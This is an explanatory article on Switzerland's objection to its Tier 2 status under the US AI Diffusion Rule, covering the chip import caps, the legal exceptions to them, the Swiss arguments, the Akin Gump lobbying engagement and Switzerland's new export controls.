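# Switzerland's objection to its Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

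## What Tier 2 meant for Switzerland

On 13 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups with different access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. Eighteen destinations could go on buying with few limits. Switzerland was in the middle group, Tier 2, where the rule capped the computing power each country could import under licence. The Swiss government objected and tried to get the country moved up. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule.

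### Before the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, sets and enforces US export controls. It decides which goods need an export licence, and for which countries and buyers. Its authority extends beyond the US. A chip made in Taiwan with certain American technology can need a US licence, and so can the resale of a chip between foreign countries.

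The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict exports of AI chips in October 2022. According to the background section of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the first controls covered China, whose military and intelligence services BIS expected to use the chips for weapons modelling, planning and surveillance. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to other countries of concern and to any firm, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

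Those controls rested on the view that even a few chips in the wrong hands were dangerous. In 2025 BIS added a concern about large quantities, arguing that clusters big enough to train the most advanced models carried some risk of theft or diversion anywhere outside the United States, even in an allied country with good export controls. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

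Until then, the licence requirement applied to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the US regulations, which do not include Switzerland. A Swiss bank or university could order any number of Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, unless it had a parent company in an embargoed country or fell under one of the general bans on particular users and uses. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built its Alps supercomputer in that period. It unveiled Alps in autumn 2024 with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*.

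### Three tiers

The new rule required a licence for the most powerful chips to every destination in the world, and then waived or eased that requirement depending on where the buyer was. The law firm Covington laid out the resulting groups under the names that stuck:

- Tier 1: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, besides the United States itself.
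- Tier 3: Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargoes, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The strict controls on these stayed as they were.
- Tier 2: everyone else.

Twelve of the 18 Tier 1 countries are European, and ten of those are EU members. The other 17 EU members, including Austria and Poland, were in Tier 2 with Switzerland.

The rule took effect when it was announced on 13 January 2025, and BIS started counting licensed chips against the country caps that day. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and the public had until the same day to comment. Some of the security requirements for data centres were set to apply from January 2026.

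The AI Diffusion Rule was a Commerce Department regulation, although Swissinfo reported that Biden had signed an executive order. The Federal Register, the US government's gazette, classes the document as a Commerce rule and shows no executive order number (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This mattered to Bern because the list of Tier 1 destinations was an annex to Commerce's own regulations, which the bureau could amend to add a nineteenth destination.

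### The cap, and how many chips it came to

BIS set the cap in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and the TPP of an order is the sum of the TPP of its chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of the time, performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area.

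Every Tier 2 country got the same allocation, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to the end of 2027. Switzerland had as much as India. At 15,825 TPP per H100:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) per country, and the press repeated the figure. Officials almost certainly used 15,825 TPP per GPU, because the separate allowances for approved companies start at 633 million TPP and end at 5,064 million, which are exactly 40,000 and 320,000 times that number.

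Swissinfo reported a much lower limit of 16,500 chips for all of 2025–2027, which it attributed to CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* gives the quota as about 16,500 modern chips per year, or 49,500 over three years, so Swissinfo's figure was a third of the actual allocation. CH++'s other comparisons are consistent with the annual figure. It described a cluster of a million GPUs as 20 times Switzerland's three-year total, and it equated 5,064 million TPP with around 320,000 H100s, which shows that it was not counting in a newer, stronger chip.

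The yearly figure is only an average, because the rule's binding text counts cumulatively from 2025. Swiss buyers could have used the whole allocation in the first year and had nothing left for the next two. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, which excluded the Alps supercomputer, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting toward the cap. The cap would have allowed fewer chips if they were more powerful, or about 25,000 with twice the H100's TPP.

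BIS would presume approval of licences until the total it had licensed for a country reached the cap of 790 million TPP, after which its policy was to refuse them. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and licences would generally run for one year. The Swiss allocation was therefore in effect first come, first served, and a company could hardly reserve a share of it for a project some years off.

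### Ways round the cap

The cap applied to ordinary licences, and BIS left several other routes open. The H100 figures here again assume 15,825 TPP per chip.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Used up the Swiss cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in Switzerland | 790 million for the country, 2025–2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Small orders | Any one corporate group | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | No |
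| National validated end user | An approved company, country by country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from Tier 1 | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company | No |
| Government assurances | The Swiss state | Cap raised to as much as 1,580 million | 99,800 | Raised it |

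The exception for small orders greatly weakens CH++'s best-known illustration. The group warned that the 20 largest Swiss companies would use up 60% of the annual quota if each used just 500 GPUs. But 500 H100s amount to about 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of what one buyer could import each year without a licence. Covington noted that such orders did not count toward the country cap, so all 20 companies could have bought their chips without using any of the quota.

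Under the exception for small orders, the seller had to ship directly to the owner and not through a distributor, the buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and all the subsidiaries of a group shared one allowance. If a Grace Hopper chip counts roughly as an H100, Alps holds more than six times the yearly allowance, so a machine of that size would not have qualified. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful graphics cards for desktop computers, had a separate exception.

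Companies could pursue larger projects by obtaining validated end user status, which BIS grants after vetting them. The White House had stated that "entities" apply for the national version of this status. Swissinfo incorrectly wrote that countries could apply, and TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* also incorrectly described it as a listing for countries. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own allowance, and by 2027 one company could have run more than six times the computing power allowed under the entire Swiss cap.

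The company had to meet strict conditions in return. Its data centre had to follow the controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to attest compliance every year. The company had to vet its staff for ties to Tier 3 governments, remove Chinese advanced chips and certain network equipment from its supply chain, report its chips and customers to Washington twice a year, and allow on-site inspection of its records. It also needed BIS's permission to train the largest models in Switzerland, those trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer published the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

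The rule is unclear about whether a company could obtain national validated end user status without its government's involvement. The guidelines for validated end users make the status conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, but elsewhere in the rule BIS wrote only that it "may" seek assurances between governments before granting it. If the arrangement was mandatory, no Swiss company could have qualified until Switzerland had reached one with the United States.

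BIS could raise Switzerland's cap by up to 100%, but only if the Swiss government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, which was empty when the rule was published. A private buyer could start the process by applying for more chips than the cap allowed, and had to name the officials in its own government with whom the US government should talk. Even with a doubled cap, Switzerland would have stayed in Tier 2.

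### Where the company came from

BIS considered where a buyer was located, where it had its headquarters and where its ultimate parent company was. It had applied such a test since 2023 to firms from China and other embargoed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the test to Swiss companies, so their operations abroad were also affected.

Under the rule, a German company building a large data centre in Germany could import chips without a licence after signing a one-time certification. A Swiss company building one there could not, because this exception excluded any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1. Above 1,700 H100s a year, the Swiss company needed either a licence or validated status for its German site.

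It is harder to say how BIS would have judged the licence application, because two provisions overlap. One presumes approval for any shipment to a Tier 1 country, which covers Germany. The other applies the country allocations to companies from outside Tier 1, which covers the Swiss owner. Covington read the rule as presuming approval for all shipments to Tier 1 except those to firms from Tier 3, which would favour the Swiss company. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also points that way, because it counts licensed chips against the host country's allocation, and Germany had no cap. So the Swiss company would probably have got its chips, but with more paperwork and less certainty than its neighbour. It could also have rented capacity from the neighbour, except to train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold.

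OpenAI and Anthropic both had offices in Zurich by early 2025. Having its headquarters in the United States did not entitle a company to licence-free treatment in Switzerland, because for chips that exception also required the buyer to be in Tier 1. But a US company could apply for universal validated status, which was closed to Swiss firms and allowed data centres in any country outside Tier 3 on a single authorisation. It then had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 25% outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Switzerland, which was more than the national cap, and none of them would have counted towards that cap.

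A US company without that status needed a licence for anything beyond small orders. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security counts chips bought under these licences against the host country's allocation, wherever the buyer is headquartered. Yet Covington reads the rule as letting a Tier 1 company in a Tier 2 country keep its presumption of approval even after the cap was reached. An American data centre in Zurich could therefore have used up the Swiss allocation and kept growing, while Swiss companies faced a policy of denial.

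## The Swiss argument against the classification

Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, responded to the rule on 26 January 2025, thirteen days after BIS announced it, in an interview with NZZ am Sonntag, the Sunday edition of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In Swissinfo's translation, he called the American categories "difficult to understand" and said that the government first had to find out the reasons for them. He asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow down development in Switzerland. Swissinfo's 27 January newsletter, *Switzerland Today*, also quoted him calling the restriction an "own goal" for the United States, because researchers at ETH, the federal technology institute, produce innovations that matter to Americans. He was in contact with the US and would try to overturn the decision.

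The news desk of Digitec, a Swiss electronics retailer, reported that the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), the federal office in charge of trade policy and export controls, was still analysing the consequences. According to Digitec, SECO stressed that many US companies, including Google, run research centres in Switzerland.

Researchers and business groups added their own objections over the following days. The combined Swiss case has three premises: Switzerland is as reliable a partner as the countries in Tier 1, the cap would damage Swiss research and industry, and some of that damage would fall on the United States. None of the speakers presented the argument in quite this form, and some of the premises are stronger than others.

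### Did Bern have any warning?

The government appears to have been surprised, judging mostly by its behaviour. Almost two weeks after the announcement, the responsible minister was still publicly asking for the reasons. Swissinfo's *The Week in Switzerland* described the government's reaction as "bewilderment".

It is less clear whether anyone in Washington had told the Swiss about the rule in advance. The White House said the rule followed ten months of engagement with companies, members of Congress, and foreign allies and partners, but it did not name the governments. NZZ am Sonntag asked Parmelin whether the US had first listed Switzerland as a trustworthy state and then removed it. According to Digitec, he answered this and many other questions evasively and referred to the ongoing talks.

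The *Switzerland Today* newsletter went further and wrote that the US had removed Switzerland from a list of allied countries. Until January 2025, the published chip controls listed only the countries that needed a licence, so they contained no list of allies from which Switzerland could have been removed. If Switzerland was ever on a list of favoured destinations for AI chips, the list was an unpublished draft, and the newspaper's question is weak evidence that one existed.

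The Swiss government knew which way US policy was heading. The Federal Council's annual report on foreign economic policy, *Bericht zur Aussenwirtschaftspolitik 2024* (2025), came out two days after the rule. It said that the US meant to make it harder for China to obtain the most modern technology, and that export controls imposed for security reasons were gaining in importance. So Switzerland's Tier 2 status probably surprised the government much more than the further tightening of US controls did.

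### Is Switzerland as reliable as the Tier 1 countries?

*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (Gibson Dunn, 2025) quotes the two criteria BIS gave for Tier 1. The governments concerned had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and had created conditions in which companies would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the US and its partners. The White House summary also included technology protection and alignment with US interests.

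The US government does not appear to have published a specific reason for placing Switzerland in Tier 2, so everything below about its motive is inferred from where BIS placed other countries.

Neutrality alone does not explain Switzerland's Tier 2 status, though a neutral state might seem a poor fit for "common national security" interests. Ireland is also neutral and was in Tier 1, while neutral Austria was in Tier 2. NATO membership does not fully explain the tiers either. Poland and Portugal are members and were in Tier 2, whereas Ireland, Japan and New Zealand are not members and were in Tier 1. Membership may have helped, since eleven of the twelve European countries in Tier 1 belonged to NATO, but 19 of the alliance's 30 European members were not in Tier 1.

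Trade with China is another possible reason for Switzerland's Tier 2 status. Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014, and in August 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) described the country as squeezed between the rival powers while it sought to update the deal. American officials may well have disliked this, but such an agreement did not by itself keep a country out of Tier 1, since Australia, New Zealand and South Korea also had free trade agreements with China and were all in that tier.

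That leaves the risk that someone in Switzerland would pass chips on to China. This reason is the closest to the published criteria, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because any evidence would be in intelligence files or licensing records. Switzerland's Tier 2 status is weak evidence that US officials suspected this, since the tier, as Gibson Dunn noted, included both close US allies and countries that US officials had long treated as evasion risks.

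A role in making chips might explain some of the favoured places, Taiwan and the Netherlands above all. It would not explain New Zealand.

None of these factors alone explains how BIS assigned countries to tiers. The assignments are consistent with BIS either weighing several factors together or making a political judgment about each country.

Gibson Dunn offered a more specific explanation, that the US government believed Tier 2 countries had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that the US and Tier 1 countries had put in place in recent years. If so, "reliable partner" means something narrower than Swiss speakers had in mind. CH++ pointed to decades of dependable relations and close economic and scientific ties, which a country can have while still lacking a particular export control.

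Switzerland's record on export controls was good in one respect. In an August 2025 memo on machine tools and sanctions, SECO (2025) lists Switzerland as a member of the Global Export Control Coalition, along with the US, the UK, all 27 EU members and nine others. All 18 Tier 1 destinations are in the coalition, but so are 20 places that BIS left out of Tier 1, so membership could not have been enough for Tier 1 status. (Gibson Dunn lists one of the 20, Cyprus, in Tier 3 because of a US arms embargo, which leaves 16 EU members in Tier 2.) Because the memo is about keeping goods out of Russia, it is only indirect evidence of how Switzerland would handle chips that a Chinese buyer wanted.

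The Swiss position was weaker on new technologies in January 2025. The Federal Council complained in its report that individual states, notably Russia, were blocking agreement on common controls for these technologies in the traditional export control regimes, which decide by consensus. Several governments had responded by adopting controls outside those regimes. Switzerland did the same, but the additions to its control list took effect only on 1 May 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

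This fits Gibson Dunn's explanation, though the question is far from settled. EU members apply a common regulation on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), yet BIS split them between tiers. National additions to the EU list might account for the split, but BIS did not publish a country-by-country comparison that would let anyone check.

CH++ weakened its case by writing that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1, when most were not. The comparison with Ireland is a much stronger argument for Switzerland. Although it can't show that the US was wrong about Switzerland, it does show that Washington owed an explanation, which is roughly what Parmelin asked for.

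### What the cap would have cost Switzerland

If each of the 10,752 Grace Hopper chips in the Alps supercomputer counts as one H100, the machine comes to about 170 million TPP, a little over a fifth of the Swiss cap for 2025–2027. The existing chips did not count towards the cap, but a second Alps would have used up that share. The same number of chips with twice the power would have taken 43%.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) had enough chips for the time being, its associate director Maria Grazia Giuffreda told Swissinfo. She worried that restrictions might affect a future upgrade, for example one between 2028 and 2032, if they persisted.

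BIS had set a cap only for earlier years. In the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS undertook to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Giuffreda was worried about a cap that BIS had not yet set. It might have been generous, but a computing centre can't order a machine without knowing the limit.

CH++ expected a more immediate shortage. Its example, in which the 20 largest companies use up 60% of a year's quota, doesn't support this, because orders of that size were exempt from the cap and would have amounted to only 20% of the full three-year quota. Its stronger argument was that cloud providers, banks, drug companies, research institutes and start-ups would all share one quota. A few cloud providers placing large orders could have used it up.

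The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, so Switzerland could import more chips per inhabitant than most of them, and roughly 160 times as many as India. This does little to help Switzerland compete with Germany and the UK for AI researchers, but it makes CH++'s description of a strict cap on the whole Swiss economy and population seem overstated.

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, raised a planning problem that would exist even if the cap were large enough. He told Swissinfo that his institute was already considering how many chips it might need over the next five years, and that this was "impossible to plan" without knowing whether its orders would go through. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its allocations as a three-year roadmap meant to give industry predictability, but this covered only three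 of the five years Salathé was considering. During those three years, EPFL could have used a BIS online dashboard to see how much of each country's allocation had been licensed, but it could not have reserved a share for later.

The exception for small orders would have helped EPFL somewhat. At 1,700 H100s a year, an institution could have bought about 5,100 over three years without counting toward the cap, nearly half as many chips as in the Alps supercomputer. However, BIS counted orders against the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips. EPFL and ETH Zurich, which runs CSCS, are both federal institutions, so they would have had to share a single allowance if BIS had treated the Swiss state as their common parent. The rule does not settle whether it would have.

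For Swiss universities, which had not needed a licence before, the exception meant a new certificate and an annual limit. The White House presented it as an improvement, with faster processing for universities, medical institutions and research organisations. This was true for buyers who had previously needed a licence.

About a week after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that used chips more efficiently, which could help a country facing a chip quota. Salathé thought existing chips would go further, but that cheaper AI would also speed up development and increase the demand for chips. He also pointed out that chips go out of date every few years, so a country can't rely on its existing stock for long. These are forecasts, and he gave no figures for Swiss demand.

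BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, a restriction that got less attention in the Swiss debate. It applied to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and were more capable than the best open model. BIS would presume denial of a licence for companies headquartered outside Tier 1. A Swiss bank or drug company would probably have been unable to run such a model on its own servers, however many chips it owned.

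BIS's reasoning partly answers Parmelin's question about slowing development. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the ceilings for companies with national validated end user status about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters that it expected the most advanced models to require. The delay was therefore deliberate, at least for companies that wanted to train frontier models, but it applied to all of Tier 2, and nothing suggests that BIS had Switzerland in mind. The ceiling was also very high for Switzerland. By 2027 a single validated company could have owned the equivalent of some 30 Alps machines, and neither CSCS nor EPFL spoke of plans near that scale.

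### What it would have cost the United States

Parmelin's "own goal" argument assumes that the US benefits from research done on American chips in Switzerland. Rahul Sahgal, chief executive of the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, told Swissinfo that Swiss research institutions rely heavily on US chips, so restrictions could limit the exchange of knowledge between the two countries. He said American companies with research centres in Switzerland might then invest less there.

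The argument is weakest for those companies' own laboratories, which were SECO's main example. BIS restricted where chips could be installed, so an American employer could still have let its Zurich researchers use machines in the United States. If it wanted chips in Switzerland, it could have applied for universal validated end user status. It could also have sent the weights of its most advanced models to its Swiss site without a licence if the site met BIS's security standards. The rule would have meant more paperwork for Google in Zurich, but it would have given the company little reason to leave.

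Parmelin's point about ETH is stronger, because Swiss universities had none of these privileges. If they fell behind, American companies that hire their graduates and build on their published work would lose out too. How much they would lose is unclear, since neither Parmelin nor Sahgal gave a figure. Switzerland also had little leverage as a customer. Swissinfo noted that no other country came close to making the latest chips, so Swiss buyers could not credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

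US officials' reply to these arguments was that they wanted to stop China from getting through third countries what it could not buy directly, a concern that had little to do with Switzerland itself. Gibson Dunn notes that, besides buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad without ever taking possession of a chip. This risk remains even if the host country is friendly and well governed, because the customers are private companies and may be hard to trace.

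The rule had a second motive. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, explained in January that if AI was going to be the central strategic technology of the coming years, US officials wanted the most capable systems to be physically under the control of the US and its closest allies. The "own goal" argument does little to counter this aim, because an official who held that view could grant that Swiss research was valuable to the US and still want the largest clusters elsewhere.

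The American case is also incomplete, because it does not explain why a worldwide risk justifies a cap on Switzerland in particular. Chinese customers could rent from a data centre in Frankfurt or in Zurich, but BIS dealt with the risk in Germany through certifications and conditions on use, without a cap. The cap was also set at the same level for Switzerland and India, so it could not reflect the risk of diversion in either country. To justify treating Germany and Switzerland differently, Washington needed to show that Germany had better safeguards or was a closer ally, and it made neither comparison in public.

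Some American analysts accepted the rule's aim but criticised its treatment of friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* discussed the effect on allies and partners under the heading "collateral damage". In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of country tiers, with more effort against smuggling and better terms for major partners such as India, Israel and Poland.

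## The effort to move Switzerland to Tier 1

On 5 March 2025, less than six weeks after Parmelin said he would try to overturn the decision, his ministry hired a Washington law firm, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, to get Switzerland into Tier 1. Firms that lobby in the US for a foreign government must disclose their contracts, contacts and payments under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The firm's side of the campaign is therefore unusually well documented. What Swiss officials did on their own is much harder to follow.

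### The contract

Akin Gump (2025) filed its letter of engagement with the US Justice Department on 14 March. The client was Parmelin's ministry, the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research. Juergen Boehler-Royett Marcano, head of SECO's division for export controls on industrial goods, signed for the Swiss side.

Kevin Wolf signed for the firm. Under Barack Obama, he had been assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, which is a senior post at BIS, the agency Switzerland needed to persuade.

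For $30,000 a month, the firm would do the work "ordinarily incident" to convincing the US government to make Switzerland a "Tier 1" country. The letter lists four tasks:

- advising on which Trump administration officials, members of Congress and congressional staff to approach
- meeting them, with or without Swiss officials
- preparing talking points and other documents
- drafting comments to the US government on why Switzerland should be in Tier 1

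The letter doesn't mention the less ambitious options in the rule, such as a doubled cap or validated end user status for Swiss companies. SECO may have pursued these separately, but it hired the firm to seek reclassification.

The letter mentions tariffs only as an example of separate legal advice on trade that the client might request, which would cost extra, at an hourly rate 20% below the firm's standard one. It also left the two sides free to agree on other matters later. They signed it four weeks before Donald Trump announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. The Tamedia newspapers, which broke the story in Switzerland, therefore overstated the contract's scope when they took the provision on legal advice to mean that it also covered possible lobbying against that tariff, as reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

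### Whom the firm contacted

Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), filed in July, covers the first half of the year and has 41 entries for SECO:

| Date in 2025 | Entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 1 meeting in person | Swiss position on the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 14 March | 4 emails | Meetings for State Secretary Helene Budliger Artieda, the head of SECO |
| 31 March to 11 April | 12 emails | Meetings for Ralf Heckner, the Swiss ambassador |
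| 17 and 29 April | 4 emails | Staff-level meetings |
| 30 April | 3 calls or online meetings | The rule and the Swiss position on it |
| 7 May | 3 meetings | The rule |
| 8 May | 7 emails | Meetings for Heckner and Ivo Germann, head of the Foreign Economic Affairs Directorate |
| 4 and 10 June | 7 emails | Staff-level meetings |

Seven of the 41 entries are for conversations about the rule. The other 34 are for emails asking for a meeting, and the firm did not record which of them led to one. There may have been fewer than seven conversations, since the firm sometimes makes a separate entry for each participant in a meeting.

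Forty of the entries name congressional staff. They worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate's Commerce and Foreign Relations committees, and seven members: Senators John Barrasso, John Cornyn and Amy Klobuchar, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Brian Mast, Michael McCaul and Keith Self. The House committee oversees export controls, and all four representatives sat on it. The Senate Banking Committee, which has the same role in the Senate, does not appear in the entries.

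The remaining entry is a meeting on 10 March with David Feith. The firm describes him as a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, but that is probably a later job title. According to US press reports, Feith was the National Security Council's senior director for technology until the White House dismissed several of the council's staff in early April. If so, the firm took the Swiss case to a White House official responsible for technology within five days of signing the contract, and lost that contact less than four weeks later.

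The firm listed no one from BIS or the rest of the Commerce Department, although BIS could have moved Switzerland to Tier 1 itself. Members of Congress could only press BIS to do so or pass a law.

The firm is unlikely to have omitted such contacts. In the same statement, it reported messages to the chief of staff of the US Trade Representative on behalf of Cambodia. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, also lists several contacts with the chief of staff of BIS on behalf of Costa Rica. But Swiss diplomats could have spoken to BIS themselves, and the firm would not have had to report a conversation it took no part in.

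Four people at the firm began working for SECO on the day of the contract. The best known was Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a former Republican congresswoman who had chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Wolf was not among the four, which suggests that he gave advice and left the lobbying to colleagues. Under the letter of engagement, staff would register as foreign agents only if their work required it.

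The firm was still seeking meetings for Germann and Heckner on 8 May, five days before BIS announced the rescission. It sent its last seven emails for SECO in June, after the tiers had been dropped. The Swiss may have wanted to discuss whatever would replace the rule, but the only subject listed in the entries is a request to meet at staff level. The engagement ended on 30 June.

### What it cost

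SECO paid the firm three times:

| Date in 2025 | Payment |
|---|---|
| 24 April | $34,791.73 |
| 19 May | $34,568.52 |
| 19 June | $35,577.69 |
| Total | $104,937.94 |

Akin Gump reported no further payment from SECO in the second half of 2025 and no longer listed it as a client.

The engagement lasted almost four months, so the monthly fees would have come to about $120,000. The firm received $15,000 less than that, which is $15,000 more than three months' fees. It labelled all three payments "services rendered", so they could include some hourly advice, for example on tariffs. The firm spent $964.10 on its own expenses for SECO, mostly on meals.

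World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips*, broadcast during the campaign, put the spending at half a million francs without giving a source. Switzerland actually paid a little under 90,000 francs at the exchange rates of the time, and even a full year at $30,000 a month would have cost only a little over 300,000 francs. The station's figure might have been a budget ceiling that allowed for hourly work.

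This was a small account for the firm. The United Arab Emirates, also in Tier 2, paid it about $2.3 million in the same six months. Akin Gump lobbied for the Emirates on a much wider range of subjects, from defence to energy, so the difference in fees does not measure how much each government cared about chips. From January to March, its work for the Emirates included sending congressional offices dozens of requests for meetings about AI and MGX, an Emirati investment company. Many other governments were also trying to be heard on AI that spring.

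### Comments to BIS and questions in Parliament

BIS had set a 15 May deadline for public comments on the rule, and the firm's fourth task was to draft comments for Switzerland. It is unclear whether the Swiss government submitted any. BIS announced the rescission two days before the deadline, which would have left the government little reason to file if it had not already done so.

The July statement is only weak evidence on this point. Akin Gump reported distributing informational materials for the Marshall Islands, Palau and Cambodia, but none for SECO. But the firm might not have counted a formal comment as informational material, and SECO could have submitted the comment directly.

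On 4 March, the day before SECO signed with the firm, Simone Gianini, a member of the lower house of the Swiss Parliament, the National Council, submitted an urgent question on US restrictions on exports of AI chips to Switzerland. A review of the spring session by the Swiss Science Council (2025), which advises the government on science policy, gives the question's title but not the Federal Council's reply, so it does not show whether the government told Parliament about the contract or its chances of success.

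SECO said very little about the contract in public. The Tamedia newspapers found it through the US disclosure rules, and SECO confirmed their report on 8 April. It told the news agency Keystone-SDA only that the "specialised American law firm" was supporting Switzerland on AI chips. SECO did not answer a question about the costs, according to the agency's German report, March-Anzeiger's *Seco engagiert US-Lobbyfîrma für den Zugang zu KI-Chips aus den USA*. The monthly fee had already been in the Justice Department's public register for more than three weeks.

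### SECO in Washington

Budliger Artieda went to Washington in March to meet the new administration. In four emails on 14 March, the firm asked the staff of Senator Barrasso and of Senate committees, among others, to make time for the state secretary. The firm recorded no resulting meetings.

The state secretary met the chief of staff to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s top trade official eases tensions with US during Washington visit*, SECO described the atmosphere as friendly and said its delegation had refuted American allegations of unfair trade practices. The delegation also wanted to get to know the new officials and look for ways to strengthen economic ties. The article does not mention chips. SECO may have raised them anyway, but Greer's office negotiates trade and did not decide which countries belonged in Tier 1.

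Tariffs then became far more urgent. On 2 April Trump announced a rate of 31% on Swiss goods. A 10% tariff applied from 5 April, and the remaining 21 percentage points took effect on 9 April, but Trump suspended the higher country rates for 90 days that same day. Budliger Artieda flew back to Washington on Sunday 6 April and planned to stay until Wednesday. On Tuesday 8 April, SECO had to answer questions about both the tariffs and the lobbying contract. It would not tell reporters whom the state secretary was meeting or whether the talks had made progress.

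Swissinfo reported that the April trip was meant to prepare for a visit by Parmelin and Karin Keller-Sutter, who was both Swiss president and finance minister. They were due in Washington from 22 to 26 April for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The visit would have given them a chance to raise the classification with more senior officials than the lobbyists had reached, but Switzerland also needed relief from the tariff at the time.

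The tariff inevitably took priority because it affected exporters of all kinds of goods at once, whereas the chip cap had not yet blocked any purchases. Budliger Artieda, Heckner and Parmelin were also responsible for both issues. Eleven of the 12 emails requesting meetings for the ambassador went out between 31 March and 3 April, the week of the tariff announcement.

The firm recorded no conversation about the rule between 10 March and 30 April. The tariff dispute could explain much of this gap, although getting an appointment in Congress can take weeks even without one. The hourly clause in the contract shows that SECO expected to treat tariffs and chips separately. There is no sign that SECO offered Washington a trade concession in return for Tier 1 status, or that American officials asked for one.

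### The new Swiss export controls

On the day Trump announced the tariff, the Swiss government amended the Goods Control Ordinance to add new technologies to the list of dual-use goods that need an export permit. This was more directly relevant than the tariff to Switzerland's reliability as a destination for chips. The changes took effect on 1 May.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) presented the amendment as a response to the blockade of multilateral export controls and as a way to align Swiss rules with those of Switzerland's main trading partners. This official explanation was unrelated to the American tiers. Switzerland had traditionally copied its list from international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, but Russia had been blocking updates to those regimes.

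Baker McKenzie traces the amendment to December 2024, when the Federal Council acknowledged the stalemate and told Parmelin's ministry to draw up a list of additional goods in coordination with Switzerland's main trading partners. This was about a month before BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule probably did not prompt the new controls. The ministry submitted its list at the end of March.

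The additions included quantum computers, the cooling systems and amplifiers used with them, and, closest to the American concern, computers with advanced integrated circuits. A Swiss company that wanted to resell an AI server to a Chinese buyer already needed a US licence if the chips inside fell under American controls. If the server met the thresholds on the new Swiss list, the company would now also need permission from the Swiss government, and Swiss authorities could stop the shipment under their own law. The new controls did less to restrict remote access, because a Chinese customer who rents computing power from a data centre in Zurich takes no goods out of the country.

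Neither the Federal Council nor Baker McKenzie linked the amendment to Switzerland's Tier 2 status, and the lobbying contract does not mention the amendment. But in March 2025 the same ministry was both finishing the control list and paying a law firm to argue that Switzerland belonged in Tier 1. Its officials must have seen that the list would help their case, even if they had started it for other reasons.

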